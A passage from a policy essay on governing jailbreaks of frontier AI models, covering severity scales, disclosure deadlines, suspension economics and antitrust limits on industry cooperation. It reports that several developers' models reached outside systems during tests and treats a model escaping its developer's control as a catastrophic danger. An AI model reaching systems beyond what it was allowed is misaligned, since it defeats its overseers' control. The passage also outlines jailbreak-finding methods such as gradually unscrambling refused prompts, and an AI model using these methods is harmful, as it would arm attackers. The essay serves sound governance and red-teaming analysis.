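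Alpine's broader legal challenge to FINRA has failed so far. Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the lawsuit in April 2026, holding that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. Alpine planned to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

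An AI body with compulsory membership would probably face the same limit, so the agency overseeing it would have to review any ban on a developer before the ban took effect. The law is less clear about suspending a single model for a few weeks. The developer would stay in business, but it could not recover the weeks in which its model was ahead of the competition, so a court might see that loss as irreversible too.

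It would be safer for the industry body to recommend an urgent suspension and for the agency to order it, though the agency would then need engineers who could check the evidence within a day or two.

A voluntary body could expel members more freely, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning depended on membership being mandatory. But expulsion would also matter less, because a developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could go on selling its models.

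### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried peer pressure with almost no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and relations with neighbours.

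The programme did not specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require outsiders to check their assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had not expelled any company for this.

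*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and about 160 by 1996.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted the pounds of each one that a factory released. Each pound counted for more if a smaller spill of that chemical triggers an emergency report. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a factory would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

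Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were cautious about saying the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not helped.

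The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Anyone who looked only at Responsible Care's members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the program.

King and Lenox attribute this to companies being able to join for the good name and skip the work. Their data are limited, because members may have reported emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and the study did not measure accidents. The oil spill commission quotes a more favourable analysis, in which executives of leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. That may well have happened, but King and Lenox found no sign of it in the emissions data.

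The study also covers an early version of the programme. By 2002 the industry had brought in a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a government report King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the programme. He concludes that successful programmes are usually backed by outside checks and a threat from government or campaigners.

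### What makes peer pressure work

Four conditions account for most of the difference between these industries.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Brokers | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could cripple the whole industry | Weaker, but the law makes firms join | A shared reputation |
| Inspection rights | Outside teams in every plant | FINRA's own examiners | Companies assessed themselves |
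| Real sanctions | Higher premiums and possible loss of insurance | Fines and expulsion | Expulsion, never used |
| A feared regulator | The NRC can close a plant within days | The SEC can overrule FINRA and bring its own cases | No agency enforced the programme |

Frontier developers meet the first condition only in part. They suffer for one another's failures, as they found in the summer of 2026, but they can gain customers as soon as a rival's model goes offline. Responsible Care is also a warning that companies with a shared bad reputation can try to improve it without reducing the danger.

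AI developers have hardly any right to inspect one another. Outsiders see a frontier model only when its developer chooses, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Copying INPO exactly would mean sending Google's engineers into Anthropic for two weeks, where they would learn how it trains its models. Permanent inspectors barred for a time from joining a competitor would be better. Peach Bottom suggests that even good inspectors need help from insiders, since INPO raised the plant's grade five months before the shutdown. A confidential line for employees and contractors might have exposed the sleeping operators sooner.

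The biggest gap is the lack of sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum cannot fine a member or suspend a model, and it has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. Compulsory insurance may be the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy, provided the insurer could see inspectors' grades.

The Forum would also have to decide whether to represent its members or discipline them. INPO leaves lobbying to other groups, but the American Petroleum Institute both lobbies for oil companies and writes safety standards for them. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had fallen to a level almost any company could meet.

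Since June 2026 AI developers have had good reason to fear the government, but their fear differs from a nuclear operator's. The NRC spent a week checking the tip about Peach Bottom before it acted, and Philadelphia Electric, which held the licence, knew that its operators were supposed to be awake. Anthropic lost Fable 5 about a day after the Treasury Secretary heard of the jailbreak, and it had no comparable rule to follow. A developer that cannot tell what would prompt the next order may put its effort into staying on good terms with officials, which wouldn't necessarily make its models safer.

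## When a developer counts as having declined, and what measure fits

The managers at Peach Bottom knew which rule their operators were breaking. For an AI developer to know which rule it is breaking, officials would have to decide four things before the next dispute: how severe a danger must be, how strong the proof must be, how long the developer has to respond, and which measure comes first. The answers depend on one another, because a severe danger justifies acting on weaker proof, and a mild measure requires less danger and less proof than a shutdown.

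### Scoring a jailbreak

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic listed four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth: how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
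3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A fuller draft followed in July. Anthropic would add up the four scores and convert the total into a level on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak has revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

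The draft's main example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

On the published facts, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would also score zero, because weaker models could do the same things. The technique would still have scored well on ease, since the prompt was just "fix this code", according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Its discoverability is harder to score, because the technique was simple but Amazon had reported it privately. The draft gives full marks to a technique so simple that it might as well be public, and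 zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

On 12 June, however, Anthropic had not yet finished its comparison with other models. An official who believed that only a Mythos-class model could do this work would have given a high score for capability gain. Much of the dispute over severity therefore depended on the result of an experiment that engineers could have started that afternoon. The score is meant to rate the technique, but Anthropic published results only for the flaws in Amazon's report. A tester should also try the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find, because an attacker would do the same.

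Measuring against available alternatives has a drawback too. If one careless developer sells a powerful model with poor safeguards, attackers gain an alternative, and jailbreaks of every comparable model score lower. Officials could deal with this by treating comparable models as a group. If three of them give the same dangerous help, all three developers should get the warning, and none should be able to use the other two as an excuse.

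### When to tell the government

After Anthropic's July draft, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has nearly the same criteria. Each criterion gets a score from zero to three, and the total becomes a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but under its ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. It also plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks, Business Standard's *Explained* reports. There is no public sign that a government has adopted either scale.

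Neither scale sets a level at which a developer must tell the government. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks but has not said what score counts as significant. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start putting preliminary protections in place immediately. The administration may have set a level in the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the framework.

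The developer should not be the only one scoring a report's severity, whoever sets the level. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that AI companies grade reports about their own models, often against private criteria, and have good reason to grade them low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. In his experience, they listen but dispute the severity, then decide for themselves how long to take to fix the problem. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent expert to hear appeals and companies to publish how often they overrule the expert.

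A simpler rule would be to tell the government whenever either company scores a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above. The developer could not then keep officials out by giving the jailbreak a low score. A rival could exaggerate, but it would have to do so in writing, and the only immediate result would be a test.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the government do the scoring. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process to take in reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. They would rate each jailbreak on criteria much like Anthropic's, plus "depth", meaning whether it works for one exchange, a long conversation or a long stretch of work by an AI agent. Depth matters because breaking into a network usually takes many steps.

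CNAS also wants monthly meetings between officials and developers, because jailbreaks can suddenly become easier to find. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute developed a way to find them without access to a model's inner workings. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses, then scrambles the text until some get through. The attacker then gradually removes the scrambling, adjusting the attack to keep the share that gets through high, until it works on ordinary text. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

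Testers can measure how easy a jailbreak is to find by how much it costs to find one. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques on each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those models above $14,200. A dollar figure is easier to check than an opinion about how easy a technique is to find. But it holds only for the methods the testers used, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that someone did find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

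### Dangers that the scales leave out

Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Officials could adapt them to chemical and biological weapons fairly easily, since the same four criteria apply. The scales are of little use when no attacker is involved.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Nobody had used a jailbreak prompt, so there was no technique to rate by how easy it was to use or discover. Business Standard cites Microsoft's view that companies should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access. That measure suits escapes better than rating the technique. Officials would want to know which systems the model entered, what it did there, how long it took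 anyone to notice, and whether the model still has the same access.

Reckless training is an even harder case, because a rival cannot show from outside that a developer is training a model without proper monitoring. The evidence would have to come from employees or from evaluators inside the company. The closest thing to a threshold is the developer's own published safety policy, and a developer that keeps training after breaking that policy has arguably declined to act. But companies can rewrite their policies, so the law would have to set a minimum. The first measure would have to be an inspection, because taking a product off sale does not stop a training run.

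### What counts as proof

In June officials described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic objected that they had offered only "verbal evidence". Both descriptions may have been accurate. A verbal report from a trustworthy source should be enough to justify questioning the developer and starting tests within the hour, but not any measure that takes a product away from its users, because others can't reproduce a finding from a verbal report alone.

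A reproducible demonstration is much stronger evidence, because the rival hands over its prompts and transcripts and anyone with access to the model can check that it produces the output. Independent replication also rules out a fluke or a mistake in the rival's set-up. To show how serious the output is, the replicating laboratory must also try the same tasks on other models, as CNAS recommends, and ask specialists what an attacker could do with the results.

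The laboratory also has to try the jailbreak enough times. If a jailbreak works 2 per cent of the time, a laboratory that tries it 20 times has about a two-thirds chance of seeing only refusals, and may wrongly conclude that the rival made the finding up. It needs about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Attackers can keep trying too, so a jailbreak that usually fails may still be dangerous.

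The burden of proof should shift as the case proceeds. At the start, it would be enough to divide it as suggested earlier for an industry panel, with the rival proving that its jailbreak works and the developer proving any defence it raises. Before restricting the model, and again each time it renews the measure, the government should have to show that the danger is likely and serious enough to justify the particular measure it has chosen.

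Once an order is in force, the developer has to prove that its fix works, because only the developer can make the fix. This is fair only if the order includes a test that a real product could pass. At one stage in June, officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that no current model could meet.

If attackers are already using a jailbreak, waiting for replication could be a mistake. Officials could instead act on the rival's demonstration alone, as long as the measure expires after a day or two unless an independent laboratory has confirmed the finding.

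### How long a developer should have

Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products have argued over response times for decades. The closest parallel to a rival's warning is Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. Its *90+30 policy* gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, though a company that is nearly ready can ask for up to 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days and can ask for up to three more.

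The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, passes reports from researchers to companies and allows less time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. The centre may publish sooner if the threat is especially serious, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system. It generally counts from its first attempt to contact the company, so a company gains no extra time by ignoring its messages. Secrecy no longer serves its purpose once there is evidence of attacks, so CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises everyone involved to be ready to publish whatever advice they have immediately.

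Companies take these deadlines seriously partly because exceptions are rare. Google Project Zero (2019) counts ten extensions in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. It found that one company became 40 per cent faster at responding over seven years, and that another responded to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often. These are Google's own observations about two companies, and the first may have had other reasons to improve.

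AI developers should need less time than this because a developer that runs its own model can change the filters for everybody at once, whereas software fixes have to reach millions of devices. A 90-day deadline would also cover most of the period in which a frontier model earns back its cost. But Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes in June, which left time only for a shutdown. It later needed about two weeks to review Amazon's report and train a new filter. A reasonable schedule might therefore allow one day to acknowledge a report, three days for a reasoned answer and two weeks for a fix, with hours instead of days if attacks have begun. One day for an acknowledgement is realistic because Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

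The consequence of missing the deadline would also have to change, from publication to a referral to the government. Publishing a software flaw hurts the company, but it helps customers protect themselves, if only by switching the product off. People threatened by a jailbroken model may not be its customers, and a published jailbreak would mostly help attackers.

Project Zero's newer practice would be easier to copy. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which product it affects and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details (Willis 2025). The same announcement about an AI model would let customers and officials know that the developer had a deadline. Willis hopes that people no longer find the mere existence of a software flaw alarming. The events of June 2026 suggest that officials still find flaws in AI models alarming in this way, so any announcement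 should probably wait until a neutral tester has scored the finding.

### Silence, refusal, dispute and partial repair

Silence should count as declining once the deadline has passed, because otherwise it would be a developer's easiest response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, with screenshots in which the model explained step by step how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies don't respond because acknowledging a report creates a record that could help someone sue them. An automated reply should therefore not count as an answer. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that many developers have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, and it would be unfair for the deadline to start running when someone emails the wrong department. Every frontier developer would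 first have to publish an address for warnings.

If a developer flatly refuses to act on a rival's warning, the rival has no reason to wait and should be free to go to the government the same day. Similarly, the security company VulnCheck normally gives software makers 120 days, but under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that timetable may no longer apply if the maker says it won't fix the flaw or issue an advisory.

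A reasoned dispute is different because it gives other people something to check. It identifies the claim the developer rejects and includes the developer's own test results. A statement that the company has looked into the matter and considers it minor would not qualify. CERT/CC publishes its own assessment alongside the company's disagreement. For AI, a dispute should go to a neutral laboratory, and the countdown to the deadline for a fix should pause while the laboratory works. It should pause only once, and only for a few days, so that developers can't use disputes to stall. If the laboratory confirms the danger and the developer still does nothing, the developer has declined.

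By this standard, Anthropic probably had not declined when the June order arrived. Politico's government sources said that Anthropic's chief executive had asked for more time and information three days after the model went on sale. But if David Sacks was right that the chief executive simply refused, Anthropic had declined.

Partial repair is the hardest response to judge. Anthropic's new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is less worrying for Fable 5 than it sounds, because Anthropic expects the answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might notice a hundred attempts. The fairest test is to score the repaired model again. If the jailbreak now falls below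 the level at which the government must be told about it, the developer has done enough, even though the repair is imperfect.

Sometimes a developer makes every reasonable effort and a serious danger remains. CERT/CC allows more time when a fix is difficult, while Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise the severity score because the flaw will stay open longer. These approaches are compatible, since a temporary restriction can protect the public while the developer takes the extra time to finish the repair. Officials who impose such a restriction should say publicly that the developer has not declined anything. Declining is a reason for a fine, but any restriction on the model should depend on how dangerous the model is.

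### A ladder of measures

CNAS suggests responses ranging from patching one jailbreak to making wider changes to a model's safeguards, limiting access to people who have proved their identity, and ending public access. The table sets out one possible ladder of such responses, and its time limits are only illustrative.

| Measure | Evidence that should be enough | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, with a duty to keep records | A verbal report from a source that officials can identify | When the developer answers, or after 7 days |
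| Independent test | A written report with prompts and transcripts | When the results arrive, or after 7 days |
| Fix by a set date | A replicated finding at or above the level for notification | When the fix passes a new test, with a review after 14 days |
| Partial restriction | A reproducible demonstration of a severe danger | After 14 days, unless officials renew it on fresh evidence |
| Suspension | Replication, and reasons why a partial restriction would not work | After 14 days, on the same condition |
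| Recall of that version | Replication, a full hearing and no workable fix | After 90 days, unless a new review confirms it |

A partial restriction might block one kind of task, limit a model to verified users or cap how long its agents can work without supervision. A suspension takes the model offline while the developer repairs it. A recall withdraws that version, and the developer has to replace it with a safer one. Once people have downloaded a model, none of these measures can retrieve their copies, and officials can only protect the likely targets, for example by helping hospitals and power companies fix their software. CNAS also recommends such help for serious jailbreaks.

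Officials may skip the milder measures at the top of the table. If a model is already helping people break into water systems, they should restrict it immediately. But they should have to explain in writing why a milder measure would not have been enough.

The orders have end dates because officials have little reason to hurry once a model is off the market. If nobody notices a danger that officials have prevented, lifting an order can only get them into trouble. With an automatic end date, the model returns to the market unless officials act. The end date should also come soon, because the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a first emergency order could cover half of a model's most profitable period.

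Officials can apply proportionality more easily if they ask, as courts in Europe do, whether a measure reduces the danger, whether a milder one would reduce it just as well, and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The June order did poorly on the first question, at least as the Commerce Department wrote it, because it restricted foreigners although an American could have used the same jailbreak. It reduced the danger from Americans only because Anthropic had no way to tell them from foreign users. A filter on software security work would probably have been a milder alternative. Whether even the filter's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks depends on how likely and how large the harm was.

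### When a suspension is worth its cost

Officials might compare the harm a suspension would prevent with what it would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause $200 million of harm a day. Suspending it would prevent all of that harm but cost $50 million a day in lost sales and in work that customers cannot do.

In the earlier illustration, the chance of danger was about 17 per cent after a rival's warning alone. The expected harm is then about $35 million a day, which is less than the $50 million a day that suspension would cost, so officials should leave the model on sale. If an independent test confirms the warning, the chance rises to 65 per cent and the expected harm to about $130 million a day, so they should suspend it. The expected harm equals the cost of suspension when the chance of danger is 25 per cent, because a dangerous model would do $200 million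 of harm a day.

A partial restriction might prevent half of the harm but cost only $5 million a day, because most customers never use the blocked function.

| Measure | Cost per day | Expected net benefit per day at a 17% chance of danger | At a 65% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Partial restriction | $5 million | about $12 million | about $60 million |
| Suspension | $50 million | a loss of about $15 million | about $81 million |

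The restriction is worth imposing after the warning alone, and suspension becomes the better choice once the test result supports the warning. If the restriction could prevent four fifths of the harm instead of half, it would be better than suspension even at 65 per cent. Officials who consider only whether a shutdown is better than nothing will therefore shut down some models they should have restricted instead.

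On the same figures, restricting the model is the least costly option while the laboratory runs its two-day test. Restriction costs about $45 million, counting the harm that still gets through, compared with an expected cost of about $70 million for leaving the model alone and $100 million for suspending it. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 2 per cent. The restriction then prevents only a little over $2 million of expected harm a day, less than it costs, so officials should lift it.

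The break-even point also works as a standard of proof. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Under that test, the model would stay on sale at a 40 per cent chance of danger, even though the expected harm of $80 million a day would exceed the $50 million cost of stopping it. The right threshold depends on how severe the danger is. If each step up a severity scale means five times as much harm, suspension would be justified at a 5 per cent chance for a jailbreak one step above this example, and at 1 per cent for a jailbreak two steps above. For a jailbreak one step below, the harm would be $40 million a day, so suspension would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain of the danger.

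Real officials would have to estimate all these numbers quickly, and companies would argue over every one. The developer would exaggerate the cost of a suspension, and the rival would exaggerate the harm from the model. Officials would also have to count the harm a suspension causes. A model that finds software flaws helps people fix them, so taking it away may leave some systems open to attack for longer.

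### When the harm has no limit

This arithmetic assumes that the harm has a limit and that people can recover from it. Suppose that the dangerous model, besides causing $200 million of ordinary harm a day, has a one in 1,000 chance each day of helping to start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. This adds $1 billion to the expected daily harm and lowers the break-even point from 25 per cent to about 4 per cent. In the earlier illustration, 5 per cent of new frontier models were dangerous. That is above the new break-even point, so officials would have to suspend every new model on its first day, without waiting for a rival's warning.

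If the chance of an epidemic is one in 100,000 instead, it adds only $10 million a day. The break-even point returns to about 24 per cent, and a rival's warning alone is again not enough. The decision depends almost entirely on whether the chance is nearer one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and officials currently have no test to determine which. The calculation doesn't help when the loss is unlimited, as with human extinction, because even a tiny chance outweighs any cost.

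Leaving such dangers out of the decision would be worse, since they are the main reason to have emergency powers. Because officials can reinstate a suspended model within hours but cannot undo an epidemic, they have good reason to act early on weak evidence if a few days of testing could improve it. This does little to justify a long suspension, which also has lasting effects. A developer cannot get back the months in which its model was ahead, and after a few mistaken shutdowns companies may stop telling the government about their models' dangers.

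The law could therefore treat a short list of catastrophic dangers separately, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. For these, a reproducible demonstration would justify an immediate suspension at odds well below the usual break-even point. To keep remote dangers off the list, an independent specialist would have to describe how the model's output could lead to the disaster and which steps an attacker would still have to complete without the model's help. The first suspension would last only as long as testing required, perhaps a week. A renewal would require new evidence, because otherwise the same guess about the chance of an epidemic could justify extending the suspension indefinitely.

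## What competing companies may lawfully share and do together

Officials can test a rival's finding within a week only if companies hand over prompts and compare results. US antitrust law allows more of this cooperation than company lawyers may fear. One company can warn the government about a competitor with almost no antitrust risk. Several companies can exchange technical findings about dangers if they don't share their commercial plans. But if they agree to punish a developer for declining to act, for instance by all refusing to sell its models, they may break the law even if the developer is in the wrong.

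### Warnings to a government

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, protects companies from antitrust liability when they ask the government to act. In *Noerr*, truckers sued a group of railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The railroads won, even though they had used deceptive methods. The Court restated the rule in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), saying that companies are immune if the restriction on competition results from a valid government decision they urged.

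Anthropic therefore probably could not have sued Amazon under antitrust law over the Fable 5 shutdown, even with proof that Amazon wanted to damage it. This would be true even if the other companies that reportedly called officials had planned their calls together, since the doctrine also covers joint petitions.

There is an exception for sham petitions, in which a company uses the procedure itself to hurt a competitor and does not care about the decision. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company brought it to burden a competitor with the process. Few strategic complaints would count as shams under this test. Company B's complaint in the earlier illustration, with a one in ten chance of success, is weak but probably not hopeless, and B does want A's model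 suspended, so antitrust law would do little to stop the complaint.

The Supreme Court tolerates deception in a public campaign for a new law, but a company that deceives a court, or an agency that decides on evidence, can face antitrust liability. It is hard to say which of these a chief executive's phone call to the Treasury Secretary resembles. A formal complaint procedure, with written evidence and a reply from the developer, would be much closer to a court proceeding, so a rival that lied in one would take a greater legal risk than one that lied by phone.

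### Exchanging findings

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves (*per se*) and don't consider whether the prices were reasonable. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Anyone who wins an antitrust lawsuit can usually collect three times what they lost.

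An exchange of jailbreaks would normally come under the rule of reason and should be easy to defend. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies meant technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Under the same approach, Amazon could send Google the prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, but not the launch date of Amazon's next model.

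Companies that test competitors' unreleased models, as Elon Musk has proposed, would find it harder to stay within these limits, because their testers would learn what the models can do and roughly when they will go on sale. A neutral laboratory could run the tests instead, or each company could keep its testers apart from the people who plan its products.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said in September that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. In April reporters asked Omeed Assefi, then the division's acting head, about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He would say only that the department monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). For ordinary exchanges of findings,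 antitrust law is more a feared obstacle than a real one, but as Felstead points out, fear of a lawsuit can prevent useful cooperation even when the lawsuit would fail.

### Agreeing to slow down or to shun a developer

Companies have more reason for this fear when they discuss how fast to release models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, supported the call the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, arguing that an illegal agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' own public statements.

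The subscribers suing the companies say they don't object to them asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects such requests from antitrust liability. To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed with each other to slow down, because each company is free to slow down on its own.

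An agreement among AI companies to slow development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public. One of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent officials and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Companies would have a stronger argument that a joint safety test gives customers a more reliable product, which is a benefit to competition.

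Jointly refusing to deal with a developer is about as risky. In 1941 the Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and it did not matter whether the copying was itself wrongful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each independently stop selling Fable 5, if their contracts allowed, but an agreement by all three to drop it until Anthropic fixed a flaw would look very much like a boycott by companies whose services a competitor needs. They could not defend the agreement as a way to get the government's attention, because the Court rejected that argument in *Allied Tube*.

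Competing companies may jointly tell a developer that its model is dangerous, and they may jointly write to the government if the developer declines to act. Legal problems begin when the companies agree on what action they will take against the developer themselves.

### How boiler makers used a safety code

A joint safety body also creates a risk that one member will turn its rules against a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how this happened in the boiler industry.

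The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes, and 46 states had adopted its code for boilers. A boiler that runs dry can explode, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, made one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

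John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter from McDonnell & Miller asking ASME whether a device with a delay would meet the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as was routine, so he answered a letter he had helped write. He called the answer "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it.

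The answer warned that with a delay, nobody could be sure the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. An appeals court later pointed out that a device with a delay would still cut off the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough.

Hydrolevel demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. ASME conceded in its reply that the code did not forbid delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. In 1974, after a newspaper story, ASME investigated and cleared everyone, having failed to discover that James had helped write the original letter. His part came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee the next year. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned for salvage, except the lawsuit.

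The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable, even though its officials had acted in McDonnell & Miller's interests. The Court reasoned that customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be better off not knowing what its officials did. The dissenters objected that ASME received at least 20,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that a single fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. The parties eventually settled for $4.75 million.

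### How steel companies packed a meeting

In *Allied Tube*, the established companies used votes. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments copy into law. In 1980 the code approved steel tubes for carrying wires through buildings, and Indian Head wanted plastic ones approved too. An expert panel agreed, although there was some scientific reason to worry that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings.

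The association's members made the final decision at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubes, and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote no. The companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses for them. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed, but the association's board rejected the appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules but had not broken them.

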